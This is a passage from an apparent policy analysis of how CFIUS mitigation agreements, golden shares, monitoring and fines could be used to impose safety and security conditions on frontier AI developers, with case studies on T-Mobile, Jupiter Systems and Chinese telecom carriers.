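DeepMind's founders sought a similar safeguard when Google bought the company in 2014, and they obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. In 2019, the magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement would give the board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI able to match humans across most tasks) that DeepMind created. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once in its original form. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal*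 reported that Google had ended talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

No government was a party to the DeepMind promise. Once Google owned DeepMind, the founders were Google employees, and nobody outside the company had a right to know whether the board met. Under Britain's current screening law, a minister who found that such a takeover posed a national security risk could issue an order requiring a similar board, a minimum number of meetings and access to the minutes.

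### Proposals for government stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies. He described a plan in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which could pay its returns to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

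The following month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea that each leading AI company should give 5 percent of its shares to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), which noted that no legal mechanism existed for such a plan. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

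These proposals are about sharing profits, and owning shares does not necessarily bring control. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The U.S. Steel share, by contrast, gives the government strong vetoes but no claim on profits.

A large financial stake could even harm safety. A government that paid households a dividend from OpenAI's profits would lose popularity if it delayed a profitable model. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating a company it partly owned. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this concern. A veto share with no dividend avoids the financial part of that conflict.

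### A security director at an AI developer

In the $2 billion deal, CFIUS could most easily justify a security director who monitored the foreign fund. The director would check that the fund's observer received only edited board papers, and any technical partnership between the fund and the developer would need the director's approval. Giving the director a role in testing models for dangerous behaviour would be harder to justify, as would the testing duties themselves.

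A director could not evaluate a frontier model alone. The developer's managers know far more about the model, and they decide what goes into the board papers. A director with a background in defence contracting might not notice that the most worrying test was missing from a safety report.

The agreement could reduce this problem by giving the director a small technical staff and a budget that the developer funds but cannot cut. The director should also receive the outside testers' full report. The director could then concentrate on whether management has dealt with what the testers found, which a good board member can judge. Suitable people would still be scarce, because many experts in frontier AI own shares in a developer or hope to work for one.

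A safety director also needs allies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its legal right to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had given the public little explanation, which made their decision hard to defend. A single security director who voted against a popular launch would be in an even weaker position. The director would probably achieve more by reporting a broken term to officials, because the government's powers do not depend on employees' support.

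### A golden share in an AI developer

A golden share could give the government a veto over a few decisions closely tied to foreign investment, such as storing model weights abroad, selling control of the developer to a foreign company, or removing the security director. CFIUS could link each of these to a risk of foreign access. A veto over every model release would face the same legal difficulties as a duty to delay releases.

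Few developers would agree even to the shorter list. Nippon Steel accepted the golden share because a president had already blocked its takeover, worth almost $15 billion. If one fund offered a frontier developer $2 billion, the developer would not be under the same pressure. A golden share is therefore most plausible when a foreign company wants to buy a whole developer, or when a developer is almost out of money.

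The charter rule that makes unapproved actions void would also be less useful in AI, because a court cannot undo the publication of model weights the way it can undo a change of headquarters.

A president could also use the veto for political ends, such as agreeing to a developer's merger only if its chatbot described the administration more favorably. Such a bargain might never become public, since a threat can work without leaving a formal record. We know about the Granite City threat because the White House chose to announce it. Interest groups will pressure even a president who uses the veto honestly. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argues that the U.S. Steel share put Trump in a difficult position before the 2026 elections.

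An agreement could limit this danger by giving the veto to a monitoring agency instead of a named politician. The agency would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, leaving out secret details, or the veto would lapse. A veto on safety grounds would also need a written finding from the testers. These rules would make abuse harder to hide, but a president could still pressure the agency.

The government may also want AI companies to move faster. Most of the U.S. Steel vetoes are meant to keep plants open and maintain investment. If officials had similar vetoes over an AI developer, they could stop it from closing a data centre or cutting investment, even if it wanted to slow down for safety reasons. A government-appointed director from an office like the Investment Accelerator might well vote for an earlier launch.

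A veto lets the government stop something but does not oblige it to. An administration that wanted rapid deployment could leave its golden share unused for years without breaking any rule. A security director with a fixed term, removable only for misconduct, would be somewhat better protected from such a change in policy. The agreement could also require the director to notify the monitoring agency and the relevant committees of Congress whenever the developer released a model with an unanswered test finding. The administration might still do nothing, but it could not claim to be unaware of the finding.

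## Monitoring compliance after the deal closes

After a deal closes, officials can no longer withhold approval, so they must check whether the company keeps its promises. The Treasury assigns every mitigation agreement to at least one monitoring agency, a CFIUS member that checks compliance. Since 2019 it has also assigned itself to each new agreement, alongside another agency. The Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice do most of the other monitoring.

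### How agencies check compliance

Monitoring can start with a kick-off meeting, where officials introduce their team and settle questions about what the terms mean. The law also requires a compliance plan for each agreement. The plan names the responsible agency and sets out how and how often officials will check compliance, and what they will do if the company does not cooperate.

The company then nominates people to oversee compliance, such as a security officer, and officials interview and approve them. One agreement that GAO examined gave the company 14 days to nominate an officer. The candidate had to live in the United States, hold only American citizenship and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Officials also approve the company's policies, such as those on cybersecurity. Agreements often give officials a fixed period to object, after which they may lose the chance, so an overworked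 agency could be stuck with a weak policy for years.

After the deal closes, the company sends periodic reports, answers officials' questions and must report any actual or suspected breach. Colin Costello, a lawyer and former intelligence representative to CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that companies report most breaches themselves. Treasury officials told GAO that most breaches are minor, such as a missed deadline, and tend to happen while a company is still setting up its procedures. Both accounts cover only known breaches, so they would not include a serious one that a company had successfully hidden.

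When a company breaches its conditions, agencies usually agree on a repair plan with it, whether or not they also seek a fine. After one serious breach, Defense officials had the company hire an outside auditor to determine the extent of the problem, and asked it to preserve its records. An AI developer would need to keep detailed logs from the first day, because without them an auditor could not tell whether someone had copied the model weights.

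Most agreements also let officials inspect the company's premises, records and systems, in person or remotely. Officials agree on an agenda with the company before a visit. They interview executives and ordinary employees, check who can enter rooms and log in to systems, and often bring specialists such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. Afterward, they send the company their findings. In one case, they told a company to update a policy and its staff training.

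Officials would need the right to search an AI developer's systems without warning, because the developer could delete a stray copy of its weights or change access permissions within minutes. Advance notice of an inspection does little harm at a factory, which is hard to rearrange overnight. Interviews with engineers could be as valuable as these searches, since an engineer may mention a shortcut that managers left out of their reports.

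### The 2024 audit

GAO's auditors interviewed officials at the five agencies that manage the most agreements, read their internal guidance and studied 19 agreements. The 19 were not a representative sample, so the counts below illustrate common terms but do not generalize to all CFIUS agreements.

| Term | Agreements that included it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff who meet set criteria | 17 |
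| Government right to inspect | 16 |
| Specific policies or procedures | 11 |
| Outside monitor or auditor | 8 |

The auditors found that agencies had too few officials to monitor the agreements. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but officers had about 27 each. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked staff. Treasury officials thought visits should generally take place at least once a year, but for many agreements they made about one visit every three years.

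Enforcement could also be slow. All members must agree before CFIUS imposes a penalty, yet no document set out the steps, the time limits or how to resolve disagreements. Officials told GAO that this had delayed their response to some breaches. A delay of a few months would matter more in AI than in most industries, because the developer might have replaced the model by the time the agencies agreed.

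Ending an old agreement was similarly difficult. Officials did not know what evidence they needed to justify it, and requests typically took many months.

The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and had carried out three by mid-2025, according to GAO:

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| Document a process for enforcement decisions | Open; the Treasury had a draft by April 2025 |
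| Document a process for reviewing, changing and ending agreements | Done |
| Write down the aims of the Treasury's increase in monitoring staff | Done |
| Analyse whether the larger staff is sufficient | Open |
| Hold regular meetings between agencies about staffing | Done |

The enforcement process may now be complete. In August 2025, GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* highlighted the risks of foreign investment. The next letter, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), does not, and it says the Treasury has completed four priority recommendations but does not name them.

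Under the new review process, CFIUS considers every two years whether to end each agreement. This should free staff from what Costello calls "zombie" agreements, which address risks that have faded. An AI safety duty would face the same review. A developer could argue that its investor no longer posed a threat, even if its models had become more dangerous, and the nexus requirement would make that a strong argument.

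### How often officials visit

CFIUS reported that monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about half the 79 it reported for 2024. The table also includes 2023 figures from the U.S. Treasury and 2022 figures from Morrison Foerster's *The Long and Winding Road*. The last column gives the number of agreements per site visit.

| Year | Agreements monitored | Site visits | Implied average interval |
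|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 214 | 44 | 4.9 years |
| 2023 | 246 | 43 | 5.7 years |
| 2024 | 242 | 79 | 3.1 years |
| 2025 | 234 | 40 | 5.9 years |

The average interval rose from about three years to about six, but probably few companies are on a six-year schedule. Agencies may visit a company with a complex agreement or a poor record several times a year, and one with a simple agreement rarely or never. If ten companies received two visits each in 2025 and another 20 received one, the remaining 204 agreements received none. For some of those agreements, officials may only need to confirm that a factory still makes a certain part.

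The average also leaves out the work of outside monitors, who may deal with a company every week. A frontier developer would probably be a high priority for visits. But CFIUS does not publish how often its agencies visit the riskiest companies, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies get enough attention.

#### The effect of the shutdown

A government shutdown interrupted the work from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to Gafni, Gooding and colleagues (2026) in *Stable caseload despite long government shutdown*. CFIUS reports more than 120 days of paused deadlines for cases from 2025, but most of those days fell in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security alone went without funding for 76 days, until 30 April, as Mitchell and Dumbacher (2026) describe in *CFIUS Un-Tolled*.

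The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days. At the 2024 pace, officials would have made about nine visits in that time, but the total for the year fell by 39. Officials may also have lost time to preparation and to the backlog afterwards. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026) suggests that the backlog affected other parts of the committee's work. Even so, the shutdown is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

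A better explanation is that visits were unusually high in 2024 and normal in 2025. MLex calculates an average of 47 visits a year over five years, or 39 without 2024, and attributes the 2024 peak to a push for compliance under President Biden.

Law firms disagree about whether policy also contributed to the lower monitoring and enforcement figures. Pillsbury (2026) thinks the figures mostly reflect a shortage of capacity. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "less strident enforcement posture", and Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also raises the possibility of lighter enforcement. Staffing figures give some support to the policy explanation. The Treasury's CFIUS programme grew from 88 full-time positions in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, though many of these staff review new deals. If the Treasury kept most of these positions, the return to the 2023 level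 of visits was probably at least partly a choice.

A developer could keep training and releasing models during a government shutdown. If an agreement gave government testers 30 days with a new model, they could spend all 30 on unpaid leave. The agreement should therefore either pause the testing period during a shutdown or require the developer to use one of the substitute testers.

### The Chinese telecoms carriers

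American officials have previously signed security agreements and then done little to check compliance. Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on the security risks of foreign carriers. In June 2020, after a year-long investigation, a Senate subcommittee reported on the group's oversight of three carriers owned by the Chinese government.

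Team Telecom had visited China Telecom Americas and ComNet only twice each, mostly in the previous three years, and had not overseen China Unicom Americas at all. About nine years passed before officials looked into allegations that internet traffic had been hijacked, according to CyberScoop's *Shoddy US government review of Chinese telcos endangered national security*. The subcommittee blamed an informal process, too few resources and a lack of legal authority.

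A Senate staff member told Federal News Network that, until shortly before the report, the three departments had three people in total to review every application and monitor every agreement. The departments had no joint process for monitoring compliance until 2010.

Vague terms made the problem worse. China Telecom's 2007 agreement had only five provisions, one of which required "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American records. Creative Collaboration's *FCC failed to monitor Chinese telecoms for almost 20 years* (2020) quotes the Senate report's finding that broad wording made it "straightforward" for a carrier to show compliance. An AI developer that promised only to follow "industry best practice" would find it just as easy.

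The government had begun to act shortly before the Senate report came out. In April 2020, a presidential order formalised Team Telecom (MeriTalk, 2020). The same month, the agencies unanimously recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorisations, partly because the company had not complied with its agreement, according to the Department of Justice. Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations* reports that officials had found breaches of at least two of the five provisions. The FCC later revoked the authorisations, according to Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*.

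Officials found the breaches once they looked closely, which suggests that earlier inspections might have found some of them. But by 2020 the government had become much more suspicious of Chinese companies in general, which gave officials more reason to look. An American AI developer with a minority investor from a friendly country might not receive that scrutiny until something went wrong.

Two visits in the 13 years after the 2007 agreement work out to one every six or seven years, close to CFIUS's average for 2025. CFIUS is better placed than Team Telecom was because it has statutory authority, far more staff and more detailed agreements. But the similar rate is a reason not to rely on visits alone, especially in an industry that releases many generations of products in six years.

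### Monitors paid by the company they watch

Outside firms do part of the monitoring. An auditor checks whether a company complied over a set period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government. The company hires and pays the firm in both cases, but officials can reject its choice of firm and comment on the firm's plans.

A monitoring firm that hopes for more work from the company it monitors has a reason to describe a serious breach as minor. A monitor who charges by the hour may be tempted to find small problems that prolong the job. To limit such conflicts, some of CFIUS's 2025 agreements required the parties to ensure that potential conflicts of interest involving monitors and auditors "do not arise or are disclosed". Officials may therefore learn of a conflict through disclosure, but the conflict remains.

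Treasury officials told GAO they wanted more staff partly so CFIUS could depend less on outside monitors. Defense officials thought the whole committee should make that decision. There appears to be no public data on whether paid monitors miss or play down more breaches than government inspectors do.

Outside firms cost the government nothing, can hire specialists at market rates and can keep working through a government shutdown. Without them, agencies that already struggle to make visits would have to do much more of the monitoring themselves.

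An AI agreement could keep these benefits and reduce the conflict by changing who controls the firm's job and income:

- The monitoring agency chooses the firm from a shortlist, and only the agency can dismiss it.
- The developer pays a fixed fee in advance into an account that the agency controls.
- The firm does no other work for the developer or the investor during the contract or for two years afterwards.
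- Officials repeat a random sample of the firm's checks.

Government spot checks of an auditor's work may be the most important measure. If an auditor has examined ten transfers of model weights, officials could re-examine two of them. A firm that left out a problem would then risk being caught and losing future government approvals.

The ban on other work would be the hardest to apply. It would rule out the big cloud companies, which understand the systems best. Large consulting firms often sell services built on the same models, and specialist testing firms may depend on developers for access and income. A strict ban might leave no qualified candidates. Officials would then have to accept some conflicts of interest and recheck more of the work.

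### Staff and skills for one frontier developer

A Defense case officer with 15 agreements can spend about three working weeks a year on each, while one with 27 has less than two. That might be enough to confirm that a factory is still open, but the draft terms for the $2 billion deal would give the officer far more to review, from quarterly audit results to urgent reports of suspected theft.

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff needed in a normal year. It leaves out the developer's own security officer and the teams that test the models.

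| Role | Full-time staff | Main work | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government case officer | 1 | Reports, deadlines, changes to the annexes | Investigation, contracts |
| Government security engineers | 1.5 | Transfer records, incidents, new data centres | Cloud systems, hardware, network security |
| Government AI specialist | 1 | Which models the terms cover, responses to test findings | Training and evaluating models |
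| Government legal and intelligence support | 0.5 | Possible breaches, threats from the investor | National security law, counterintelligence |
| Outside auditors | 2 | Quarterly checks, yearly security audit | Break-in testing, log analysis |
| Outside monitor | 1 | Daily contact with the developer | AI operations, compliance |

The figure for auditors is based on three people spending three weeks on each quarterly check and six people spending nine weeks on the yearly audit. The other figures are judgements about workload, and the true total could easily be half or twice the estimate of seven. The first year would take more work because officials have to approve staff, policies and outside firms all at once.

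Even half of the estimate would be a big change from current practice. A typical Defense agreement received a fraction of one case officer's time, and four government employees would be about a hundred times that, although case officers could also borrow specialists. Agreements with five developers would need about 20 government staff, equal to a sixth of the staff in the Treasury's entire CFIUS programme in fiscal 2024.

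Finding these seven people is harder than paying them. People who understand both frontier models and security can earn far more at a developer, and security clearances slow government hiring. At $400,000 each, the seven would cost $2.8 million a year, which is small compared with a $2 billion investment.

CFIUS could borrow some of the expertise it needs. The Energy Department already calls on its national laboratories for help with monitoring, and the Treasury's new technical office could contribute too. But borrowed experts are better suited to occasional visits than to urgent work, such as responding to a theft at night or reviewing a model due for release next week, so at least the security engineers and the AI specialist should be permanent staff.

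Officials should find the people who will monitor an agreement before they sign it. A 2008 executive order directs the lead agency to seek adequate resources for monitoring, but officials at three of the five agencies told GAO that staff availability does not determine whether they take on a new agreement.

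## Penalties, forced sales and court action when terms are broken

When a company breaks a mitigation agreement, CFIUS can respond with anything from a letter to a forced sale. For most of its history, it took little public enforcement action. The U.S. Department of the Treasury counts only two fines up to the end of 2022.

### From a letter to a forced sale

The mildest formal response is a Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal, or DONT letter. Officials use it to tell a company that they have found a breach and either will not pursue it further or need more information before deciding on a fine. They generally send one for a first, accidental breach that did no harm to national security. If the company later breaks another term, the letter can count against it.

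Some breaches that sound fairly serious led only to a letter. One company failed to keep protected information on a segregated network, and another failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. An AI developer that accidentally let an investor's engineer see restricted code might therefore escape a fine.

If a company breaks a remediation plan agreed with officials, CFIUS can fine it for that as well as for the original breach. When setting a fine, CFIUS considers how long the company knew about the problem before telling officials, how senior the people involved were and whether anyone tried to hide it.

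An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. It may be the most useful remedy for safety terms, because a judge could order a developer to give testers access instead of fining it for refusing.

CFIUS can take the more drastic step of reopening its review, which withdraws the deal's safe harbour and lets CFIUS impose new terms or refer the deal to the president. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS can do this only for material breaches that no other remedy can adequately address, so a developer would probably argue that a fine was enough. The last resort is divestment, in which the investor has to sell.

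CFIUS can also require a party that broke its terms to file all its covered transactions for up to five years. This could matter to an AI developer that raises foreign money every few months, because it could no longer close a deal first and wait to see whether officials noticed.

### How large a fine can be

A rule that took effect on 26 December 2024 raised the maximum fines, which apply per violation (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2024).

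| Violation | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| False statement or omission in a filing | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Missed mandatory filing | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater |
| Breach of a material mitigation term | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | The greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the violator's stake valued either at the time of the deal or at the time of the breach |

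The new formula for mitigation terms applies only to agreements made since the rule took effect. Agreements made between October 2018 and that date remain subject to the old maximum, according to Cleary Trade Watch.

For a $2 billion investment, the increase from $250,000 to $5 million makes no difference, because the value of the deal was always the higher figure. But the new option to value the stake at the time of the breach can raise the maximum fine. If the foreign fund's shares had tripled in value by the time it broke a term, its maximum fine would be $6 billion instead of $2 billion. The developer does not own a stake in itself, so its maximum would probably stay at $2 billion.

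### The published fines

The Treasury has published nine fines.

| Year | Fine | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated failures to set up security policies and send adequate reports |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Foreign owner missed the deadline to sell |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Foreign owner missed the deadline to sell |
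| 2023 | $990,000 | Website twice lacked a required statement about foreign ownership |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five false statements in a filing, including forged documents |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Shareholders removed the independent directors |
| 2024 | $18 million | Sensitive assets not moved to a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to protect sensitive data and report incidents promptly |

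The nine fines total about $91 million, and T-Mobile's fine makes up two-thirds of that. The five fines before 2024 total just over $3 million.

The size of the penalties does not closely follow the danger. The company with the missing website statement paid almost five times as much as the more heavily penalized of the two late sellers, whose delay left a foreign owner in place after officials wanted it gone. CFIUS had reasons for the difference, since managers were involved in the website breach and the company did not report it, while the late sellers faced a difficult market during the pandemic. But a company deciding whether to obey an order to sell could still conclude that the penalty for delay would be small.

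Published counts of the fines differ. White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* lists eight because the law firm wrote it before the Treasury added the $18 million case. Counts by year also depend on the date used. The Treasury puts the T-Mobile fine under 2024, when CFIUS resolved the case, but CFIUS sent the first penalty notice in 2023. Counting by notice date would give four fines for 2023 instead of three.

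#### No disclosed fines for 2025

By May 2026 the Treasury had listed no fine for 2025, and CFIUS mentions none in its annual report for that year. The law requires the report to describe any action to impose penalties, so the omission is fairly good evidence that CFIUS completed none.

The absence of fines from the report does not prove that there were none, because the report never gives the number as zero and CFIUS also produces a classified version. The Treasury can also be slow to publish a case, as it was with the $18 million fine. Breaches from 2025 may still lead to fines, since CFIUS was still investigating possible violations.

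### T-Mobile

The American mobile carrier T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, because the merged company would have a large foreign owner. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to take appropriate steps to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data. T-Mobile also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security, but did not disclose what the data were or who had seen them.

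T-Mobile gave a milder account. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg (2024), the company blamed technical problems that had affected a few information requests from law enforcement agencies, and said that it had reported the issue and that there was no data breach. The two accounts of the reporting could both be true, since T-Mobile could have reported the issue too late. Their accounts of the harm are harder to reconcile, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without the evidence.

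CFIUS issued the penalty notice at least 18 months after the last breach and resolved the case at least two and a half years after the breach. T-Mobile's late reports explain some of the delay. The rest may have come from CFIUS's procedures, which GAO found had slowed its response to other breaches. The fine was a record, but it was less than 1 percent of the merger's value, which was tens of billions of dollars.

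T-Mobile was also the first company CFIUS named when announcing a fine. CFIUS can disclose more about a case if the company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had. A safety agreement could therefore require the developer to announce that the agreement exists, which would make it easier for officials to name the developer after a breach.

### The $18 million case

The $18 million fine is the closest precedent for a failure to secure model weights. A foreign company was buying assets from an American business, and the national security agreement required the parties to place certain sensitive assets in a protected subsidiary when the deal closed. They did not, so the foreign buyer could have gained access to those assets.

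The foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary and pay the $18 million fine. CFIUS may waive part of the fine once the parties complete the sale and other corrective steps, which gives the buyer a reason to finish quickly. The small fines for the two late sellers in 2023 had not created that incentive.

In an AI deal, the same mistake might mean leaving model weights on servers that the investor's staff could reach. A forced sale would not recover any copies they made, so it would be safer for an auditor to confirm before the deal closed that the weights were on the protected system.

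### The first lawsuit to enforce an order to sell

In February 2026, the Justice Department went to court for the first time to enforce a presidential divestment order. The case concerns Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees that makes processors for large video walls. Every branch of the American military has bought its products. Suirui, a Beijing video-conferencing company, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million in 2020 without notifying CFIUS, according to a June 2026 investigation by the news outlet The Wire China.

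CFIUS contacted Jupiter in March 2024 and later proposed a mitigation agreement. The agreement would have made Suirui a passive owner, restricted its access to Jupiter's products and data, and required American citizens as top executives and independent cybersecurity audits. The companies refused. CFIUS then decided that no terms would be enough, and in July 2025 President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter.

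The U.S. Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026) describes weekly meetings with the companies, a visit to Jupiter's site and two deadline extensions. Suirui missed the final deadline of 3 February 2026, and the department sued six days later.

Suirui told the court that it was willing to sell on reasonable terms but also needed the Chinese government's approval. According to court filings, NanoLumens, an American company, offered to buy Jupiter for less than $10.5 million and Suirui turned it down. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American buyer. NanoLumens' chief executive described the talks as only exploratory.

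#### What the court decided

On 26 May 2026 a federal district court in Washington transferred control of Jupiter from Suirui to a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. Suirui still owns the company while the case continues.

The companies' main defence was that CFIUS had given them only summaries of its evidence. The government replied that a district court could not consider this argument, because the law sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) reports that the court let companies raise constitutional defences when the government sues them, but found that CFIUS had disclosed enough for these companies to respond.

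Suirui also argued that there was no emergency, since it had owned Jupiter for years and the government had not shown that Suirui had done anything harmful. The court answered that the risk came from Suirui's control, so the government did not need to prove misconduct. Monitoring or more time would not have helped, because either would have left Suirui in charge.

#### Jupiter's position since the ruling

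Suirui and Jupiter appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and on 3 June the district court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) reports that the receiver expected Jupiter to run out of cash by mid-July. The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II* reports that in August 2026 the company was close to bankruptcy and could find rescue money only from Suirui. If Jupiter fails, the military will lose a supplier it has used for more than two decades.

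The court acted fairly quickly, putting the company in receivership three and a half months after the lawsuit. But by then more than two years had passed since CFIUS first contacted Jupiter, and Suirui still had not sold it.

An AI safety case would be harder for the government to win than the Jupiter case, in which both sides agreed that courts could not review the president's findings and that Suirui had not sold. If the government sued a developer for breaking a mitigation agreement, it might have no presidential order to rely on. It would have to prove the breach and overcome any objections based on the limits of CFIUS's powers or on free speech.

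### Would a fine deter a developer?

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost of breaking a term exceeds the gain. The expected cost is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose the developer in the $2 billion deal could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model without the promised tests. The table compares a fine as large as T-Mobile's with the maximum fine for one violation. The probabilities are illustrative, and each is the chance that officials both discover the breach and impose a fine.

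| Chance of a fine | Expected cost of a $60 million fine | Expected cost of a $2 billion fine | Fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| 25% | $15 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $1 billion | $400 million |

A $60 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were sure to pay. The maximum fine would deter the breach if the chance of paying it were above 10 percent. CFIUS therefore has enough legal power to deter this breach, but it would need to impose a fine several times larger than any it has made public.

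Delay weakens the effect of a fine further. If the developer discounts future money by 10 percent a year, a fine paid after three years costs it only about three-quarters as much as an immediate one. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash in late 2026, so a $60 million fine would take less than 0.05 percent of it.

Some breaches are also much easier to detect than others. Testers would notice at once if a developer failed to deliver a promised model, so the main uncertainty would be whether officials would punish it. Secret copying of model weights is much harder to detect. A foreign government might also value the weights at more than any fine, and then only good security would stop it from taking them.

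The calculation doesn't account for the customers, government contracts or staff a developer could lose if it were caught skipping tests. Its executives might also worry about their own reputations. These consequences depend on people finding out, but CFIUS usually keeps offenders' names secret. Requiring the developer to publish any formal finding of a breach might deter it more than a modest fine would.

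An agreement could also set a fixed payment for each day a test is late, as Canadian law allows for broken undertakings. At $10 million a day, skipping a 30-day test would cost $300 million, more than the $200 million gain in the example. The developer would know the amount in advance, and officials would not have to agree on one after each breach. But few developers would agree to this unless they badly needed the deal.

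### Forcing out the investor

A forced sale makes sense when the investor is the danger, as CFIUS believed Suirui was, but much less sense when the developer has broken a safety term. If the developer refused to submit a model for testing, forcing the fund to sell its 2 percent would leave the model just as dangerous.

The sale could even reward the developer, because its testing duties would probably end when the fund left. A developer that wanted to escape those duties might break them on purpose and wait for the government to remove the investor.

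A forced sale might not hurt the fund much either. If its shares had tripled in value, it would make a profit of $4 billion. The sale would hurt it only if the price had fallen, if buyers offered less because they knew it had to sell, or if it valued access to the technology more than the money.

Jupiter's case shows that the American company can suffer while the government tries to remove its owner. In October 2025 a manager told CFIUS officials that the Air Force had suspended purchases of Jupiter's products because of the president's order. The Defense Department later bought more, but by then Jupiter had come close to running out of money. A frontier developer with a small foreign shareholder would face much less disruption. One that depended on a foreign owner for cash could run short of money as Jupiter did, and a developer in financial trouble may cut its security staff or sell its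 technology to whoever will pay.

A better response to a missed test would be a court order to carry it out, along with a ban on sharing technical information with the fund until the testers finish. The agreement could also keep the testing duties in force for two years after any sale that followed a breach by the developer. The legal link to the investment would be weak by then, but the clause would remove some of the incentive to break the agreement on purpose.

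### Political influence

Officials have a choice at almost every step of enforcement. They can treat a breach as minor, send a confidential letter, negotiate a plan or seek a large fine. This flexibility is useful because a late report and a stolen model deserve different treatment, but it also allows favouritism that outsiders would struggle to detect.

Senators Warren and Kim raised this concern in a February 2026 letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They cited press reports that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars. The parties signed the deal four days before President Trump's inauguration. Two of the five board seats reportedly went to executives who also held positions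 at G42, the sheikh's AI company.

The senators asked whether CFIUS had reviewed the deal and whether Trump officials had given Emirati investors special treatment. They also cited a report that the Emirates had lobbied for the fast-track programme for foreign investors. They asked for answers by 5 March, but the Treasury appears not to have replied publicly. Confidentiality rules would in any case limit what it could disclose about a particular deal.

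The government's general position is that politics plays no part in these decisions. CFIUS says it considers only national security and that a risk analysis must justify any terms or referral to the president. Senior officials must certify its decisions.

The letter is evidence of a serious conflict of interest, because the president has the final say over foreign investments and his family's company reportedly took money from a foreign official whose businesses need American approval. It does not show that CFIUS changed a decision as a result. The Jupiter case is some evidence of continuity, since officials under President Biden identified the risk and proposed terms, and officials under President Trump took the same case to court. But Suirui was a small Chinese company with few political allies in Washington. A better test would be whether CFIUS punished a politically connected company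 for a similar breach, and no such case is public.

A developer with close ties to the White House could therefore expect only a letter for a breach that might get a critic of the administration fined. Congress could make such unequal treatment easier to spot by requiring CFIUS to publish the number of noncompliance letters it sends each year and the type of breach behind each one, without naming the companies. According to White & Case, CFIUS had released no such statistics by 2024. An agreement could also set a deadline for officials to decide on a penalty, and require them to tell the congressional committees that oversee CFIUS why they decided not to punish a serious breach.

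## How binding conditions compare with voluntary commitments by AI companies

Voluntary safety commitments are not enforceable on their own, but they cover all the leading American developers, including Google and Meta, over which CFIUS rarely has jurisdiction. Some commitments also go further than a mitigation agreement legally could.

### What the companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments of 2023, the first major set of voluntary commitments. Seven signed that July, eight more in September and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises, including testing models with outside help, sharing information about dangers with governments, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. The July version covered only models more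 powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a model that only matched the best one available.

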